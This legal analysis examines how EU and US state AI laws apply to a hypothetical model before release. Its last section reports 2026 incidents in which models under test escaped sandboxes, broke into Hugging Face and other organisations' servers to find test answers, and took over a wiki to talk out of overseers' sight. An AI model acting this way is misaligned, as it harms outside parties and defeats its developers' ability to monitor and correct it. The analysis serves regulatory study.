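| Is the developer using the system in the EU as a deployer? | Yes, through its Dublin staff | No |
| Is anyone using M's output in the EU? | Yes | Only if the output is sent or sold there |
| Is M treated as placed on the EU market? | Arguably yes, under Recital 97 | Probably not, unless the work is essential to a service in the EU or affects people's rights there |

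The developer can decide which column applies by switching off the Dublin office's access until the release. It would lose some productivity for three months, and foreign companies would have a reason to keep their most advanced research jobs out of Europe. A developer with all its staff in Paris doesn't have this option. The location of the staff also has little to do with the danger, since an agent in San Francisco can reach a hospital's network in Dublin over the internet as easily as one in Dublin can. But EU authorities would find it hard to supervise work that takes place entirely in California. Any duties that apply to that work on 1 June would have to come mainly from California's own law, which expressly mentions internal use.

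## Laws with duties that begin before release

Most AI laws apply only from release, but a few duties begin earlier, when a company forecasts its training compute, starts a training run or uses its own model internally. Nearly all of these early duties require the company to write a plan, run tests or report to an authority, and very few restrict what it can do with the model.

### Notice to the European Commission

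The earliest EU duty is in Article 52 of the AI Act. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or the provider expects it to. The notice includes the estimated compute and how the provider estimated it.

M passes 10^25 operations on 6 February, but the two weeks for giving notice start earlier, when the developer knows that M will cross that threshold. The developer always planned to use 20 times the threshold and reserved thousands of chips for 100 days to do it, so it knew by 1 February at the latest. The notice is therefore due by 15 February. If the company settled its training plan in December, the notice was due within two weeks of that decision, before M existed.

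Article 55 sets out the main duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A thief could copy M's weights when training ends on 12 May, 112 days before general release, so a duty to guard them that began at release would start too late.

The Commission's guidelines seem to start these duties early, because they count a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, concludes that once a model qualifies as general-purpose, duties covering its whole life apply from the start of that run.

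To qualify, a model needs competence as well as compute. The European Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. M uses that much compute in its first 72 minutes of training, when it can produce only gibberish. But the guidelines make an exception for models that cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. On this view, M qualifies some days or weeks into training, though nobody could name the exact date, and the duties then extend back to 1 February.

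### The Code of Practice during training

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these general duties into procedures for the companies that sign it. Following the Code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive evidence. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

A signatory first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risk in the models it is developing, selling or using. It must finish this within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days. If M's developer gives notice on 15 February, its framework is due by 15 March, about a third of the way through the training that remains. (A company with earlier models will probably have a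 framework already.)

Measure 1.2 requires signatories to keep assessing the model throughout its lifecycle. During development, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated question sets, at trigger points they choose and justify in the framework. The Code suggests basing these points on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much computation the model may use when it runs, or what tools and permissions it has.

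The choice of trigger points strongly affects when a model is tested. Suppose M's developer tests M at 10^25 operations and every time the total doubles. The tests fall on 6, 11 and 21 February, 13 March and 22 April. M's training ends before the next doubling, so no more tests follow. Staff start to code with M in June, and testers give it tools and remove its safeguards, but neither event triggers another evaluation. A schedule based on access and tools would require tests at both points but might miss a new ability that appeared in the middle of training. A sensible framework would combine both kinds of trigger, and the AI Office can question one that doesn't.

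Measure 4.2 comes closest to restricting training. It allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if the signatory judges the systemic risks acceptable. The underlying commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers decisions about whether to continue developing the model, release it or use it. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safety or security measures and assess the model again.

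This brake has two weaknesses. First, the company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, and Kwon and Casper point out that it could describe its internal environment as low-risk and therefore in need of fewer safeguards. Second, the Code requires a full risk assessment, ending in a decision on whether the risk is acceptable, only before market placement and after certain material changes. At other times, the developer decides whether the results of its lighter tests call for a full one. M's developer could therefore probably finish training on 12 May without having formally decided whether M's risks were acceptable.

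The AI Office receives the detailed evidence later still. Signatories give it a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by the law firm BCLP. The report describes the risks the company identified and how it analysed them. So the AI Office could have M's framework, which describes general procedures, in March and know almost nothing about M itself until the summer.

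### A model that never reaches the market

Suppose another company trains a model identical to M, tests it, dislikes the results and deletes it in August. No customer had access to it, and no employee used it for real work. Did the company have to notify the Commission in February and assess the model during training?

On one reading, the developer had no duties at all. Article 2(8) excludes development before a model is placed on the market, and Article 3(63) leaves models in development out of the definition of a general-purpose model. If the model was never legally a general-purpose model, it had no lifecycle for the duties to cover. The Commission's view of when a model's lifecycle begins would then determine how far back a provider must look once its model is on the market, but would not make the duties start earlier.

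The opposite reading relies on Article 52, which requires a provider to give notice when it learns that a model *will* cross the threshold. This looks like a duty for the training period, when a new model is hardly ever on the market. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the wording could apply to a provider that releases a smaller model and later learns that further training will take it past 10^25 operations. That is possible, but it would be strange to write the main rule for that case.

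The deadlines in the Code also fit early notice better. One is four weeks after notice and the other is two weeks before market placement. The first matters only when a provider gives notice more than six weeks before placement, so the drafters must have expected some notices that early. The Code also repeatedly mentions models that signatories are developing or using, separately from those on the market. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the Act, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind providers either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

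During development, nobody knows for certain whether a model will be released. If the duties existed only for models that eventually reached the market, a developer would learn only later whether they had applied during development. In practice, anyone who intends to sell a model therefore has to act as if the duties apply from the start.

The notice duty probably applies during training to a model that its developer intends to sell, even if the developer later abandons it. The case for applying the Article 55 duties to such a model is weaker, because so much of the Act's wording depends on market placement. The case is weakest for a model that the developer never meant to sell or use for real work. Two identical training runs, with weights equally worth stealing, could carry different duties because the companies had different plans for the models.

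If staff rely on a model, that internal use may itself place it on the market under Recital 97. Kwon and Casper still expect the AI Office to see mainly the general framework and any reports of serious incidents, because the Code ties the Model Report to market placement. But if internal use counts as market placement, the report should be due before that use begins. For M, that would be by 1 June, two weeks before its riskiest tests.

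### Two abandoned American rules on training

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have gone further. It would have barred a developer from starting to train a covered model until it had a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. M's developer would have needed both by 31 January. The bill passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, a milder successor described in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic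 Risk* (2025). SB 53 relies mainly on publication and reporting, and sets no safety conditions that a company must meet before training.

### What three states mean by "deploy"

California's SB 53 became a model for New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment followed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* indicates. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have created a de facto national standard.

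All three laws apply to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In this example, M's developer is one of them. The laws mostly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. A test that might damage one company's servers would usually fall well below these thresholds.

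*SB 53*, as reproduced by GovBuddy, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research on the model to the exempt purposes, which could help a university that wants to study M before release.

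Employees are not third parties, so staff use of M on 1 June is not deployment in any of the three states. Giving a snapshot to an outside evaluator on 1 July is not deployment either. The preview for 40 firms is harder to classify. The exception depends on the primary purpose of *making the model available*, which most naturally means the developer's purpose. M's developer may say that it wants feedback, but the firms want to use M for their work. A court would probably look at what the developer charged, what it asked the firms to report and whether it limited how they could use M. The developer has a somewhat better argument than under EU law, which has no exception based on the supplier's primary purpose. But a company that opened an "experimental" model to hundreds of millions of people would struggle to show that its main purpose was evaluation.

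The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. A large developer's report also summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Deploying a "substantially modified" version requires a new report, but each developer's own framework sets out how it decides what is substantial, so M's November update might require a report at one company and not at another.

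| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 2028 |
| Outside access that is not deployment | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Mainly to develop or evaluate the model | Mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets, perhaps with the agency's agreement |
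| Filing before development | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

The three laws regulate internal use by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a document called a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model gets around its overseers. New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while in California and Illinois it must describe how it "approaches" each one.

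The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". None of the laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how much staff use the model, how deeply the company builds it into its systems, or how far the company relies on the results. Five hundred engineers who depend on M are surely using it extensively, while five who try it for a day surely are not. But a single agent that runs all night with permission to change the training code might be more dangerous than either group, and a test based on the number of users would not cover it.

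The word "extensively" appears only in the item about reviewing assessments before a decision. That item is the only place where the laws call for a check *before* internal use begins, so the word determines whether M's use in early June needs one. Even if that use is not extensive, M's developer must manage the risks from it and send regular summaries to the regulator, so it cannot avoid the internal-use rules altogether by keeping its use modest.

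In practice, the developer fills in the definition. Suppose its framework promises that no more than 20 employees will use a new model until the company has tested it for dangerous capabilities. If 200 employees use the model on 1 June and testing begins on 15 June, the company has broken its framework. In New York it could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the framework instead promises to review safeguards "as appropriate", the same conduct is probably lawful. A company that makes specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. Publication slightly offsets this incentive to be vague, because customers, journalists and rival companies can read the framework.

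### What the regulators receive

Large developers also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule and only has to inform the Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the new office that will supervise the law has to agree to a different schedule. The Illinois law is unclear about whether the state agency must approve the schedule itself or only later updates to it.

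If the developer sent its last summary on 31 May, the next is due three months later, on 31 August, one day before general release. M could go through all its internal use and all its tests with safeguards off before the state received any information about them. If a summary were due at the end of June instead, the state would hear about the first month.

The duty covers "any assessment", which implies that a company with no assessment to summarise sends nothing. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), by the legal researchers Arnold and Llerena, examines problems of this kind. If a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. The framework reduces this problem because the developer has to describe how it assesses risks from internal use and then follow that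 description, although it can still describe an undemanding assessment.

Arnold and Llerena also find it confusing that some states restrict what officials may do with these summaries, because the federal government would have the central role in handling a national security threat. Illinois limits access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly allows officials to share incident reports with the federal government, but has no such provision for the internal-use summaries. New York expressly allows its office to share both.

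New York and Illinois also impose a duty that begins unusually early. From January 2027, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in either state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and doesn't mention any model, so filing it is not like getting a licence to train one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company that ignored the rule from the first day of M's training until general release would owe $212,000 plus the unpaid costs, a trivial amount for a developer with revenue above $500 million.

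New York's RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If M's developer trains and uses it entirely in California, the act does not apply to M until somebody in New York gets access.

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of whether AI companies do what they promise (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

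The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law's transparency rules and with the developer's own framework. Because the framework covers internal use, the audit can cover a model that has not been released to customers. But the auditor does not have to test the model, and a developer that fully follows a weak framework would pass. An annual audit would also come too late to change how M's developer ran its tests, although expecting one might lead the company to keep better records.

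Davis Wright Tremaine lists the disclosure and whistleblower rules among the Illinois duties that begin in 2027, and the framework and audits among those delayed until 2028. The statute gives no later date for the internal-use summaries, so they seem to begin in 2027 too. If so, during 2027 a developer in Illinois has to summarise any assessments of internal use that it makes, but state law does not yet require a framework for making them.

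### A federal bill that starts with training

A bill in the US Senate would impose duties earlier and require much more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the same day that Newsom signed SB 53. The bill, as recorded in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, and nobody could deploy such a system without complying.

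The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or providing access to a system outside the developer's custody. This excludes internal use, but the duty to take part applies whether or not a system is deployed. It covers anyone who develops an advanced system for interstate or foreign commerce, and taking the first steps towards a training run is enough to trigger it. M's developer would be covered on 1 February and probably somewhat earlier.

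The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking either the duty to take part or the ban on deployment. Over the 212 days before M's release, that comes to at least $212 million, a thousand times the corresponding penalty for not filing in New York. The text therefore does not quite support Kwon and Casper's argument that the bill has no way to enforce its rules against systems that never leave the company. Their stronger, more practical objection is that the department can request a model's weights only if it knows the model exists, so a company that kept its system secret could break the law for years before anyone noticed. It is also uncertain whether a model that a company uses only for its own research is "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

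The bill has made little progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough to get it considered in committee, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. As of June, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

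### Three gaps in the early duties

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal bill, and found three gaps in how these measures treat internal use. Their comparison predates Illinois's law and New York's amendment of the RAISE Act.

The first gap is unclear scope. Research exemptions have imprecise limits, definitions of deployment leave out employees, and companies set some of the thresholds themselves. The dispute over Recital 97 and the missing definition of "extensively" are examples. Newer legislation has done little about this. Nine months after California's SB 53 became law, Illinois copied "extensively" from it without defining the term.

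Kwon and Casper also find that the laws apply fixed checks to systems that keep changing. They imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may have quite different abilities, but if the company classed each change as minor, no new disclosure was due. The quarterly summary then describes an earlier version of the system. The EU's Code handles this better in principle, because it calls for new assessments when the model changes as well as at set times. But the provider judges whether a change is material, and in the early months it also chooses the trigger points.

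The remaining gap is that regulators lack information, because outsiders have nothing to report when a model is used only internally. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's compute and uses to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. Registration in New York helps regulators identify the companies, but not their models. Article 52 helps more, at least if it applies during training, because the notice concerns a particular model and arrives near the start of training.

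When regulators hear about a model, they mostly receive the company's own summary. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to check these summaries in California or New York. The Illinois audits will partly address this, because an outsider will see the unredacted documents. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation. The RAISE Act has no such protection.

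Companies have legitimate reasons to resist fuller disclosure. Internal evaluation results can reveal how a company trains its models, and a regulator that collected them from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Kwon and Casper accept this but note that regulators in other high-stakes industries verify confidential information without publishing it.

### Which duties reach Model M, and when

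The table puts M's dates in 2027, when all three state laws will be in force. It assumes that M's developer has signed the EU Code and that its staff work on M in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The EU column follows the reading that duties apply during training. On the narrower reading, the column would be empty until M is on the market, which is arguably on 1 June. All three states and the EU also have rules on reporting serious incidents, which could apply on any of these dates if an incident occurs.

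| Date | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notice due within two weeks of knowing that M will pass 10^25 operations | No filing | Disclosure statement must be on file before development |
| 1 February, training begins | M's lifecycle begins | Company counts as a frontier developer because it intends to pass 10^26 | New York: as in California |
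| 6 February, 10^25 operations | Presumption of systemic risk; notice due by 15 February and framework by 15 March | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| 23 March, 10^26 operations | Lighter evaluations at the developer's trigger points | M becomes a frontier model, and the framework applies to it | New York: as in California. Illinois: no framework until 2028 |
| 1 June, staff use | Arguably market placement, with a full assessment and Model Report due first | Framework rules on internal use; prior review if use is "extensive"; summaries | New York: as in California. Illinois: summaries |
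| 15 June, tests with safeguards off | Continuing duties on risk and security | Whatever the framework promises | New York: whatever the framework promises. Illinois: no framework yet |
| 1 July, snapshot to an evaluator | Continuing duties | Not deployment | Not deployment |
| 15 July, preview for 40 firms | Probably market placement, if M is not already on the market | Transparency report, unless the main purpose is evaluation | As in California |
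| 1 September, general release | Model Report due before this date at the latest | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| 1 November, updated model | New assessment if the change is material | New report if the change is substantial | As in California |

The row for 15 June lists no specific rule on how to contain a model during a test. A developer in California or New York has to follow its own framework, and a signatory to the Code has to reduce the risks it has judged unacceptable. If M escapes its sandbox that day and damages another company's computers, the more useful law may be one that applies to anyone who causes damage, whether or not they have released a product.

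## Harm caused during a test

In the summer of 2026, models under test got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, as M might during the tests that begin on 15 June. These cases were the first serious test of the EU's development exemption. They also raised questions under older laws on hacking and negligence, which apply whether or not a company has released a product.

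### The 2026 cases

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack software, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. The models left the test environment and reached the internet without being told to. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin (2026), *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

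Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and made this public on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) said GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had taken part. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. On 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the main intrusion to the prototype. Sol had a smaller role, which included copying some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

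Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Meta later said that its models had also hacked real systems before deployment. OpenAI has also described tests by an outside evaluator, Irregular, in which models reached the public internet although Irregular meant to keep them off it.

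Two older cases came to light in September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. The agents used it for two months to exchange messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways their developer did not intend. A week later, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

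### Does the exemption cover an escape?

The development exemption covers testing before a model is on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) argue that the exemption means the Act does not cover the labs' tests. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the think tank cep, similarly concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

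The wording of the Act gives this view considerable support. Real-world testing is meant to gather data outside the laboratory, but OpenAI set up a laboratory test and wanted no data from Hugging Face's servers. On this reading, an escape is an accident during an exempt test and does not turn that test into real-world testing.

Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risk, disagrees. He told MLex (2026) that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. The Act's text offers some support for this view too. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development *activity*. Running an evaluation is testing, but the exemption might not cover an agent breaking into a stranger's server during one, because the break-in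 does not test anything the developer set out to test.

Exempt work has to follow applicable EU law. This requirement reads more naturally as a reminder that other laws still apply than as a condition of the exemption, so the argument that an unlawful intrusion forfeits the exemption is less convincing.

Even if Uuk is right, losing the exemption does not by itself create a duty. The duties in Article 55 apply to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) excludes research models from the general-purpose category until they are on the market. An escape does not put a model on the market in any ordinary sense, since nobody has supplied it to anyone. On Uuk's reading, the Act could therefore cover the escape of an unreleased model but impose very few duties on its developer.

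Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. He argues that if the exemption is broad enough to cover these cases, the Act needs updating, because the risk arises once the technology exists, even before the public gets access to it.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess incidents case by case. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

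That criticism seems right. A laboratory test that goes to plan will usually meet neither of the conditions in the Commission's guidelines, because it is not essential to anything the company supplies and does not affect people's rights. If the test goes wrong and exposes Europeans' personal data, it may affect their rights, but then the accident would count as placing the model on the market. The developer would discover afterwards that it should have sent the AI Office a Model Report before the test began. The Commission's position works better if staff already relied on the same model for real work, because that earlier use would then determine whether the model was on the market.

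### Was GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market?

None of this helps OpenAI with Sol if Sol was already on the EU market when the intrusion began, because the exemption would have ended. Accounts differ on whether it was. MLex describes the models involved as unreleased, and Arnold and Llerena refer to systems not yet available to the public. DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, calls Sol a released product that was available in Europe.

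The sequence of events favours DIGITAL SME. OpenAI first limited Sol to a small preview group at the US government's request, and planned a general release within weeks. Quartz (2026) covered the full launch around 9 July, and DW also places it earlier in July than OpenAI's disclosure. Techzine, a European trade publication, reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers had access. Some Europeans may have got access through OpenAI's API slightly later. ndurner reported in *GPT 5.6 release* that an EU account could not yet use Sol through OpenAI's API, but that it was available through a reseller.

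Sol was therefore very probably on the EU market by 11 July, though perhaps for only a couple of days. It could have been there longer if the earlier preview included a European company.

According to 鲍's *OpenAI发布技术报告*, a Chinese news article about OpenAI's technical report, the company also distinguishes the version of Sol in the incident from the version it sold, because the test version ran without the standard safeguards and classifiers. That difference should not matter under the Commission's lifecycle approach, because switching off an external filter changes only the system around the model.

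The same approach could even cover the prototype. If OpenAI developed it from the same large pre-training run as a model already on the market, the two would count as one model, although OpenAI never released the prototype separately. If the prototype had its own pre-training run, it was a separate model, and its status would depend on how the dispute over internal use is resolved.

### Was a report owed to the AI Office?

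Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reproduces the provision. DLA Piper (2025) sets out what counts as a serious incident: an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to

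- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a software company does not fit this list easily. Nobody was hurt, and a platform for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. The intrusion might count as serious harm to property if compromised servers and copied data are enough. If it exposed personal data, it might also have involved a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

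The Code of Practice is clearer. Signatories, including OpenAI, have two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. An attack that takes over another company's servers fits the five-day category well. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

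OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but that does not prove it had to. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company can file one without conceding that the Act applies.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. For example, if the prototype had carried out the whole intrusion without Sol, no model available to customers would have been involved. OpenAI could then have argued that it owed no report because the prototype was still in development, even though Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same damage.

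Whether Model M's developer must report an incident also depends on when M was put on the market. If M escapes on 20 June and breaks into a company's servers, the developer must report it if staff use in Dublin put M on the market on 1 June. If staff use does not count, the developer probably does not have to. If M escapes on 20 July, after the preview for 40 firms, the developer probably must report it either way.

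In the German wiki case, nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable damage, so it is hard to say which deadline applied, or whether any did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the filing. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, states that OpenAI did not report the wiki case. Both refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant.

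A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible for an event with no proven harm, but it means the AI Office hears least about the incidents that could serve as early warnings. The duty to report also depends on a company noticing what its models have done, and people outside OpenAI brought both September cases to light.

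### Critical safety incidents in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents" involving a frontier model whether or not they have deployed it, so the argument over market placement does not arise under those laws. M counts as a frontier model from 23 March, so its developer could have to report an escape in June.

The difficulty comes from the definition, which is the same in all three laws. Arnold and Llerena applied it to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, when only California's law was in force.

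| Category of incident | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was injured |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was injured |
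| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category has three parts. First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to finish the test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena note that the models may simply have used every means available. At the time, the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI added in August that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, and that some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task. This is evidence that the agents knew they might be overstepping, but it does not establish that they deceived anyone.

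Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The breach happened during an evaluation designed to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was not testing whether its models would attack a real company.

They consider the third part, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. The financial damage was limited, nobody was injured, and almost any gain in a model's abilities could raise the risk somewhat. A reasonable counterargument is that California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, provided the attack could cause harm on the required scale. The fourth category requires evidence of greater risk, not the harm itself. OpenAI has called the incident "unprecedented"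 and a "warning shot", and a regulator could cite both descriptions against it.

If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it, until about 4 August, to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. The limit is 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report.

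Arnold and Llerena identify a circular problem in the fourth category. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an incident shows greater risk, without the details that a report would contain. Even a required report may contain little beyond the date and a short summary, so officials might not learn how long the developer took to notice the escape or whether it had seen earlier warnings.

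### Hacking, negligence and cybersecurity law

A person who deliberately broke into Hugging Face's servers would probably commit a crime in most countries. Hacking laws are much harder to apply to a developer whose model breaks in during a test. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires intentional access without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive tells member states to criminalise intentional access. OpenAI's engineers intended their models to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face, and courts do not treat a model as a person capable of criminal intent.

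Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it learned who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as believing there was "no malicious intent". Although malice is not the legal test, intentional access would be difficult to prove if even the victim thinks the break-in was an accident. That would change if staff knew that an agent was inside another company's network and chose to let it continue.

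The American statute also allows victims to sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they have to show a violation of it, and the statute expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

Ordinary negligence does not require intent. A victim generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. OpenAI's own account could help a victim prove the failure to take reasonable care. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though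 it adds that this is clear with hindsight.

A developer can argue that nobody had seen an escape like this before. That argument was fair in July 2026, but it will be weak for M's developer, which has read about several. Voluntary standards also become more important here, because a court could treat the NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on incidents as evidence of what a careful laboratory does, even though the guidance is not binding.

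Showing damage that the law compensates may be the larger obstacle. English courts and many American ones restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, when nobody is hurt and no property is damaged. Courts also differ on whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. French law can compensate purely financial losses caused by fault, so the result could depend on which country's law applies. A claimant would also need the developer's logs. DIGITAL SME points out that almost everything known about the Hugging Face case came from the company responsible for it.

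Responsibility is harder to divide when an outside evaluator runs the test. If M escapes from the evaluator's computers in July, the evaluator may have set up the test carelessly, and the developer may have been careless to hand over a snapshot without adequate instructions. A court could find both at fault. Where the AI Act and the state laws require reporting, they require it of the developer, which may not know about the escape until the evaluator tells it.

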